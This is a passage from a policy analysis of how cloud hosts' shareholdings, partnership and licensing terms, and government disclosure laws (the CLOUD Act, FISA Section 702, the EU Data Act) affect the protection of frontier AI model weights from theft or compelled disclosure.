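If the host with a 27 percent stake gained 2,000 in profit this way, the gain would offset most of its 2,773 loss, and the host would spend 4.6 on security instead of 9.5. If the gain exceeded 2,773, the host would profit from a theft. Google would still have a reason not to let a spy in to help Gemini, because customers who heard that the thief had come through its data center might not trust it with anything else. But a shareholder that competes with the developer has less reason than an ordinary shareholder to pay for the last few precautions.

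The result reverses if the thief passes the model to a company that sells a cheap copy, because Gemini then loses customers along with Claude. If the copy cost the host 1,000 in sales of its own model, the host would spend 11.3, more than an ordinary shareholder would. In January 2025, investors cut Nvidia's market value by 17 percent in one day after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that was cheap to run, though it was not a stolen copy.

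A host with stakes in several developers faces the same two possibilities. Amazon owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. If Claude's weights were stolen, Amazon would recover part of its loss if customers moved to GPT, but it would lose on both investments if a stolen copy undercut the whole market. Which outcome is more likely depends on what the thief does with the weights, which a host can't know when it sets its security budget.

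Anthropic also spreads its models over six hosts, and owning shares gives Amazon a reason to protect only the copies it hosts. If each host is a separate route for the thief, Amazon still gains from securing its own copies. But an intelligence service that can choose its target may go to a smaller host. In the weakest-link version, a third company with a cap of 100 and no stake would spend only 1.8, so Amazon would have no reason to spend more than that.

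Amazon would lose money on its Anthropic shares if someone stole Claude from Nscale, so it has some reason to warn Nscale, a competing cloud, about attackers. But weak security at Nscale would also make Amazon look better to Anthropic, which gives Amazon a reason to withhold warnings. Nvidia, by contrast, owns shares in Anthropic, backs Nscale and supplies the chips, so it could press Nscale for better security without losing a sale.

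### What the FTC found in the partnerships

In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*. They had ordered documents from the companies in three partnerships: Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. The staff found that the investors had obtained shares and, depending on the partnership, rights to some of the developer's revenue, to be consulted on certain decisions, or to be its exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend a large part of the money on the investor's cloud.

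The staff were concerned with competition and did not accuse any company of breaking the law, but two of their warnings are also relevant to theft. One was that these arrangements make it more expensive for a developer to change hosts, which weakens its threat to leave a careless one. Anthropic still described this problem in its 2026 prospectus, saying that moving its work to other providers would be "costly" and "time-consuming".

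The staff also warned that the partnerships can give investors sensitive technical and business information that other companies can't get. An investor with this information would know much more about how the developer builds its models than a host that only rented out servers. A thief, who needs a model's architecture as well as its weights, could then look for the architecture at the investor too.

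Microsoft replied to the FTC report that its partnership had helped create one of the world's most successful AI startups and encouraged investment across the industry. Anthropic likewise presents its ties to cloud providers as an advantage, because they let it reach customers it would struggle to reach alone. But Anthropic also told investors, according to Business Standard, that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to computing. Neither company's argument is about protecting model weights.

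A remedy for the competition problem can make the security problem worse. Microsoft's exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud ended in April 2026, and OpenAI may now sell them on any cloud. This gives OpenAI more bargaining power, but it also means more copies of its weights, some of them at hosts that may own no part of the company.

### When the investor may use the weights itself

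Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's technology until 2032, according to HotHardware. The license covers models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence, loosely meaning AI that matches people at most work. It stopped being exclusive in April 2026. In their joint announcement of October 2025, the two companies listed model weights among the technology that Microsoft keeps rights to. Microsoft can therefore hold the weights as a licensee, not only as OpenAI's cloud host.

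Because Microsoft is entitled to OpenAI's weights, OpenAI can't use confidential computing to shut the company out, though it could still keep out most of Microsoft's staff. Nor can OpenAI solve the problem of poor security at Microsoft by moving its own work to another cloud, because Microsoft may keep its copy. Microsoft's engineers also have legitimate reasons to open the files for their own projects, which makes it harder to spot an engineer who is working for a foreign government.

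On the other hand, Microsoft builds its own products on OpenAI's models under license and would lose some of that business if a cheap copy became available. The license therefore gives Microsoft a reason besides its shares to protect the weights. That reason was probably stronger while the license was exclusive, because competitors can now sell OpenAI's models legally.

A developer that grants such a license should treat the investor as a second developer, with its own register of copies and list of approved staff. The license agreement may require this, but the public announcement described no such terms.

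### What ownership has achieved elsewhere

Fee, Hadlock and Thomas (2006), in *Corporate Equity Ownership and the Governance of Product Market Relationships*, studied more than 10,000 pairs of customers and suppliers. Pairs in which the customer owned part of the supplier did business together significantly longer. That fits the idea that owning shares helps when a contract can't cover everything. But the study didn't measure how carefully the companies guarded each other's secrets, and in AI it is usually the supplier that owns part of the customer.

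Google is a more direct comparison because it owns all of Gemini and trains it in its own data centers. If someone steals Gemini, no other company shares the loss. The example implies that Google should protect Gemini at the efficient level, while a host with a 13.7 percent stake in Claude should do much less. Yet Google's framework recommends SL4 only for a model that can fully automate AI research.

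Google may protect its models better than the framework requires. Still, if owning all of Gemini doesn't lead Google to promise protection against state attackers, its smaller stake in Anthropic is unlikely to lead it to promise that for Claude. One likely reason is that owners lose money only from harm that reaches the company, so even a sole owner has no financial reason to prevent harm to outsiders.

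Anthropic could still ask Google to protect Claude at least as well as Gemini. CoreWeave made a similar promise to OpenAI, agreeing to guard OpenAI's data as rigorously as its own. Such a promise from Google would do more to protect Claude than Google's shareholding does, because it would tie Claude's protection to that of Gemini, and Google would bear the entire loss if Gemini were stolen.

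## Whether a government can compel the provider to hand over a model

A host that prevents all theft of a model may still have to hand over data if a government serves it with a valid order. A developer that keeps its weights only on its own machines receives any such order itself and can contest it. If it rents machines, the government can go to the host instead, and a judge may forbid the host to tell the developer. No government is publicly known to have obtained a frontier model's weights this way, so whether one could has to be worked out from laws and cases that mostly concern email.

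### From a mailbox in Dublin to the CLOUD Act

In December 2013, American agents investigating drug trafficking obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails. Microsoft found that it stored the emails only in Dublin and argued that the warrant didn't reach them. A trial court held the company in contempt, but an appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. Congress changed the law while the case was before the Supreme Court. The government then obtained a new warrant under the new law, which left the justices with nothing to decide (U.S. Supreme Court, *United States v. Microsoft Corp.*, 2018).

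The central provision of the new law, the CLOUD Act, is now section 2713 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. It requires a provider to disclose communications and customer records within its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020), co-written by the law professor Peter Swire, explains that control has replaced location as the deciding factor. If the law covers model weights at all, it applies equally to copies on an American host's servers in Frankfurt and in Virginia.

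Ownership of the data makes no difference either, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019). OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave confirms that OpenAI owns its data, but a court could still order CoreWeave to hand it over. The department stresses that the CLOUD Act created no new type of warrant and did not extend U.S. jurisdiction to any new companies. A court must already have jurisdiction over the provider, but it can have jurisdiction over a foreign company that does enough business in the United States. The British company Nscale would probably qualify because of its data center business in West Virginia.

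The Act covers only providers of communication services and "remote computing services", meaning computer storage or processing offered to the public. AWS plainly fits that definition, but a company that only leases a building to one developer, as some of Anthropic's planned partners might, probably doesn't. Agents could still search that building with an ordinary warrant, but ordinary warrants generally don't work abroad.

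### What the government must show, and who can object

*Required disclosure of customer communications or records* (U.S. Code, section 2703) sets the rules for obtaining data. With a warrant, the government can get the contents of communications without telling the customer. To issue one, a judge must find probable cause to believe that someone committed a crime and that the data contains evidence of it. The government can also use a subpoena, or a court order that requires less proof than a warrant, if it notifies the customer, though it can sometimes delay that notice.

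In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of stored email, and prosecutors now normally get one. A developer would have a good argument that its weights deserve the same protection, but no court is known to have ruled on the question.

The provider can ask a judge to narrow or cancel the lesser court order if it demands an unusually large amount of information or imposes an undue burden. Terabytes of weights might count as an unusually large amount, though copying them would hardly burden a cloud company.

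The CLOUD Act also lets a provider object on the basis of foreign law, normally within 14 days. This objection is available only if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement in force. The judge then weighs the two countries' interests, the penalties the provider might face and the importance of the data to the investigation. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024, but the EU had none at the start of 2026. A host objecting to the disclosure of a French developer's data would therefore have to rely on the courts' older and less certain rules about conflicting laws.

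These objections are the provider's to raise, and it may have little reason to do so. A provider that refuses to comply risks being held in contempt, as Microsoft was, while section 2703(e) protects one that complies from lawsuits over what it disclosed under the order. The developer would bear nearly all of the loss, much as it would under a very low liability cap. Concern for its reputation can still lead a host to resist, and Microsoft fought the Dublin warrant for more than four years.

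The developer can't object to an order it doesn't know about. The U.S. Department of Justice says providers may tell their customers about an order unless a judge forbids it, for instance because the news could lead someone to destroy evidence. Its policy generally limits these gag orders to a year. The department also advises prosecutors to ask a business customer for its data directly when that is practical and won't compromise the investigation.

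### Whether the law reaches weights

Section 2703 covers the contents of a "wire or electronic communication", which federal law defines broadly enough to include most transfers of data over a network. Prosecutors already use section 2703 warrants for files in cloud storage. The rule for remote computing services covers data that a customer sent to the provider, along with data created by processing what the customer sent. The first category includes finished weights that a developer uploads, and the second arguably includes weights trained on rented chips, since the chips produce them by processing the developer's data and code. This reading stays close to the text, but it is an inference, and a court could disagree.

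The developer might not gain by proving that its weights aren't contents, because the weights might then count as "other information pertaining to" a customer. The government can get that kind of information with the lesser court order, and it never has to notify the customer.

Bedrock fits the rule less well. The rule applies to data that a provider holds "solely" to store or process it for the customer, but AWS holds a developer's weights to sell the model's answers to other people. The developer is closer to a supplier than a customer. A prosecutor might therefore treat AWS's copy of the weights as being in AWS's own possession and demand it with a grand jury subpoena, which needs no judge's approval in advance. This too is an inference. AWS could respond to such a subpoena by asking a court to protect the developer's trade secrets.

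A bigger obstacle is that a warrant has to seek evidence of a crime. If a criminal used Claude to attack a hospital, investigators could learn what he did from the prompts and logs, but almost nothing from the weights. The weights could matter if prosecutors accused a developer of stealing them from a rival, because an expert could compare the two models. An agency that only wanted to study or run Claude would have no crime to name in its warrant application.

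The Justice Department says these warrants don't permit indiscriminate collection. It also says the United States doesn't use them to take foreign companies' trade secrets for the benefit of American companies. That assurance doesn't cover taking a secret for the government's own use, though doing so would still require probable cause.

Even a valid warrant would create a security problem, because the government would then hold another copy of the weights that could be stolen. Russian agents broke into federal agencies through SolarWinds software, so a developer could reasonably ask the court to let an expert examine the model on the developer's own machines instead.

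### What a host controls when it can't read the data

The CLOUD Act gives the government no new power to make a provider decrypt data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. A host that doesn't hold the key to a stored model can therefore hand over only the encrypted file.

It is less clear whether a host controls a copy running on a bare metal server. The department cites an official explanation of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, under which a company controls data outside its physical possession if it can "freely control production" of it. CoreWeave physically possesses the server, which helps the government's case. But its staff ordinarily can't log in, and to extract weights from a chip's memory, CoreWeave might have to attack its own customer.

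American courts disagree, mainly in civil cases, about whether control of data means a legal right to obtain it or only the practical ability to do so. A host that could read the machine's memory through its firmware would be easier to compel under the second test.

Courts have also not settled whether they can order a host to build a way in. In 2016, the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way. A judge in New York refused a similar request that year. If such orders are allowed, a court might make Amazon sign altered firmware for its own AI chips, and a developer that relied on Amazon's attestation might not notice.

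### Foreign intelligence and emergency powers

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government, without evidence of a crime, order companies to help it collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the program's rules, usually for a year at a time, but not each target. Since 2024, the law has covered most service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, so it could apply to a bare metal host and perhaps to the operator of a leased building. A company can challenge an order in the special court, but it must keep the order secret, and it can't be sued for complying.

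Agencies could use Section 702 to target a foreign developer, but not one incorporated in the United States, because such a company counts as a US person. They typically use it to collect messages and files linked to identifiers such as an email address, so they could collect messages about a model if those messages have foreign intelligence value. Whether they could also use it to copy the weights from a host is a matter of inference.

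Section 702 expired in June 2026. EPIC, a privacy group, reported on June 11 in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) that the House had failed to extend the law, but that surveillance would continue because the special court had already approved the program until March 2027. The newsletter Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* gives March 17, 2027, as the date when the existing court orders run out.

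It is less certain that companies must keep cooperating until then. Nextgov's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026) reported in April that the court approves how the program operates, but only Congress can authorize it to continue. A 2008 transitional clause supports the government because it keeps existing orders in force after the law expires. In November, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told a hearing that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, but he wanted a prompt renewal so that companies wouldn't start refusing to cooperate.

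In April, the House voted 235 to 191 for a renewal that would have lasted until 2029, but the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking it up in June. By late November, Senator Mark Warner thought renewal could pass that year only as part of a larger bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that privacy advocates objected to renewing the law before the new Congress met. If Congress does not renew the law by March, a host will have a much stronger argument for refusing new demands.

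Emergency powers are less predictable. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept contracts for national defense and put them ahead of other work. The government might use it to claim a host's chips, but nobody has tested whether it could use it to obtain another company's weights from that host. In February 2026, the Defense Department threatened to use the act against Anthropic, not its hosts, in a dispute over military uses of Claude. The act also shields companies from claims for damages when they comply with an order.

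Export controls and sanctions mainly stop transfers and services. They don't by themselves give the government a copy of a model, but they can cut a customer off from its host. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court.

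### What CoreWeave must do when a government asks

A contract cannot free a host from a valid order, but it can require the host to warn the developer and help the developer object. CoreWeave promised OpenAI more of this help in 2025 than it had promised Meta in 2023.

| | OpenAI's contract | Meta's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending the service | Only for as long as a legal order or a regulator's binding demand requires | In CoreWeave's "sole discretion", if a government demand requires it |
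| Access to data for a government | Only as far as the law requires, on lawyers' advice | To comply with an order or subpoena, and for some security and technical reasons |
| Notice to the developer | Required, with an exception where the law forbids it in some clauses | Required where the law permits |
| Help in contesting the demand | CoreWeave must help OpenAI seek a protective order | None beyond notice |
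| Cost of contesting a disclosure | OpenAI pays | Meta pays |
| Liability for a compelled disclosure | None, after lawful notice and a reasonable time to respond | The same, if CoreWeave discloses only what is necessary |

Under section 2(d), CoreWeave must also help OpenAI challenge a law enforcement order to suspend the service. It doesn't have to give the same help against a regulator's demand. OpenAI stops paying for the suspended service unless its own breach was the sole cause of the order.

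The notice rules in OpenAI's contract are inconsistent. Section 4(a) appears to require written notice before CoreWeave opens OpenAI's data for a government, with no exception for a gag order. Section 6(d) requires only commercially reasonable efforts to give notice, and only where the law permits it. A court would almost certainly not punish CoreWeave for obeying a judge's gag order, so OpenAI can't count on a warning.

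Read literally, section 3(d) of Meta's contract lets CoreWeave disclose information to a government to deal with "fraud, security or technical issues", even without a court order. Meta could argue that section 4(d) forbids CoreWeave from sharing Meta's stored data except to provide the service or comply with the law. A developer negotiating a similar contract should remove the conflict between the two sections.

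Neither contract requires CoreWeave to fight an order on its own initiative, which matters most when a gag order keeps the developer from doing so. A developer could ask its host to challenge every gag order it reasonably can, to demand that the government go to the developer first, and to hand over encrypted copies where the law allows. These promises would put little burden on the host unless a government made a demand.

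### Europe's objection

Europeans worry that American law reaches data in Europe through American companies. In June 2025, a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's head of legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never give French citizens' data to American authorities without France's agreement. He said he couldn't, but that it had never happened and that Microsoft resists unfounded requests. He could hardly have given the guarantee truthfully, because the law can require Microsoft to hand over such data.

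The U.S. Department of Justice replies that many other countries also claim the power to demand data stored abroad, including France, Ireland, Spain and Britain. The Budapest Convention requires its members to have such a power over companies in their territory. If an American order conflicts with foreign law, the department says it can narrow its request, negotiate or use a treaty. If it insisted on the order, it says, courts would weigh both countries' interests. This is a fair answer to the charge that the CLOUD Act is unique, but it is less reassuring to a European developer, because most of the world's largest cloud companies are American.

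The providers mostly point to their record and their willingness to go to court. Amazon says that since it began reporting on this in 2020, it has not given the American government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. Microsoft promised in 2025 to contest any order to stop its cloud operations in Europe. A record of no disclosures is only modest evidence that frontier weights would be protected, because a government might want them far more than a company's files.

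Providers also sell "sovereign" clouds designed to limit foreign control. AWS opened one in Germany in January 2026. A European subsidiary runs it with staff who live in the EU, but the American parent still owns the subsidiary. The Justice Department says that whether a parent controls its subsidiary's data depends on the facts, so the answer may depend on whether anyone at the parent company can get the data or order a German employee to retrieve it.

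In France, the defense company Thales controls S3NS, a cloud company that uses Google's technology. In December 2025, S3NS received the French government's SecNumCloud certification, whose requirements include limits on non-European ownership. This arrangement gives Google a better argument that it doesn't control the data, though S3NS still depends on Google's software.

Even a fully European host can face orders from outside Europe. In 2025, an Ontario court upheld an order requiring the French company OVHcloud to give data stored in Europe and elsewhere to Canadian police, although French law restricts such disclosures. OVHcloud's French ownership didn't exempt it from the order because it does business in Canada.

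Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud providers to take adequate measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU when that access would conflict with European law. This rule should cover most model weights. It gives a host a legal reason to resist an American order but can't cancel the order, so the host may have to violate one of the two laws.

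In January 2026, the European Commission proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would allow restrictions on suppliers from countries it considers a security risk. It was also preparing a Cloud and AI Development Act, intended partly to set common criteria for the cloud services that public bodies buy. Such rules could increase demand for sovereign clouds, but they wouldn't change what an American court can order an American company to do.

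### American and foreign developers

Using a host adds little to what the US government can demand from an American developer, because a court can already serve the developer directly. The main difference is that an order to the host may leave the developer unaware that anyone has taken its data. Britain and Australia can send orders for evidence of serious crimes straight to an American host under their CLOUD Act agreements with the United States, but those orders may not target Americans or people in the United States. Outside these agreements, a government can use its own laws against a host with staff or servers in its territory. An American developer should therefore choose the countries where it stores its weights as carefully as it chooses its hosts.

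A foreign developer's exposure to American legal demands depends much more on its host. If Mistral kept unreleased weights only in France, on machines that no American company controlled, American investigators would usually have to ask the French authorities for help. If Mistral put the same weights on AWS, investigators could serve a legal demand on Amazon instead, and Section 702 would also become a possible route. The choice of host doesn't matter in this way for models whose weights Mistral releases publicly.

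Leaving an American host can also make theft easier. A smaller European cloud may be harder for an American court to reach but less able to resist Russian or Chinese intelligence. A European developer should compare the two risks for each model. No American order for a model's weights is publicly known, while intelligence services routinely steal secrets, so accepting much weaker security just to avoid the CLOUD Act would usually be a mistake.
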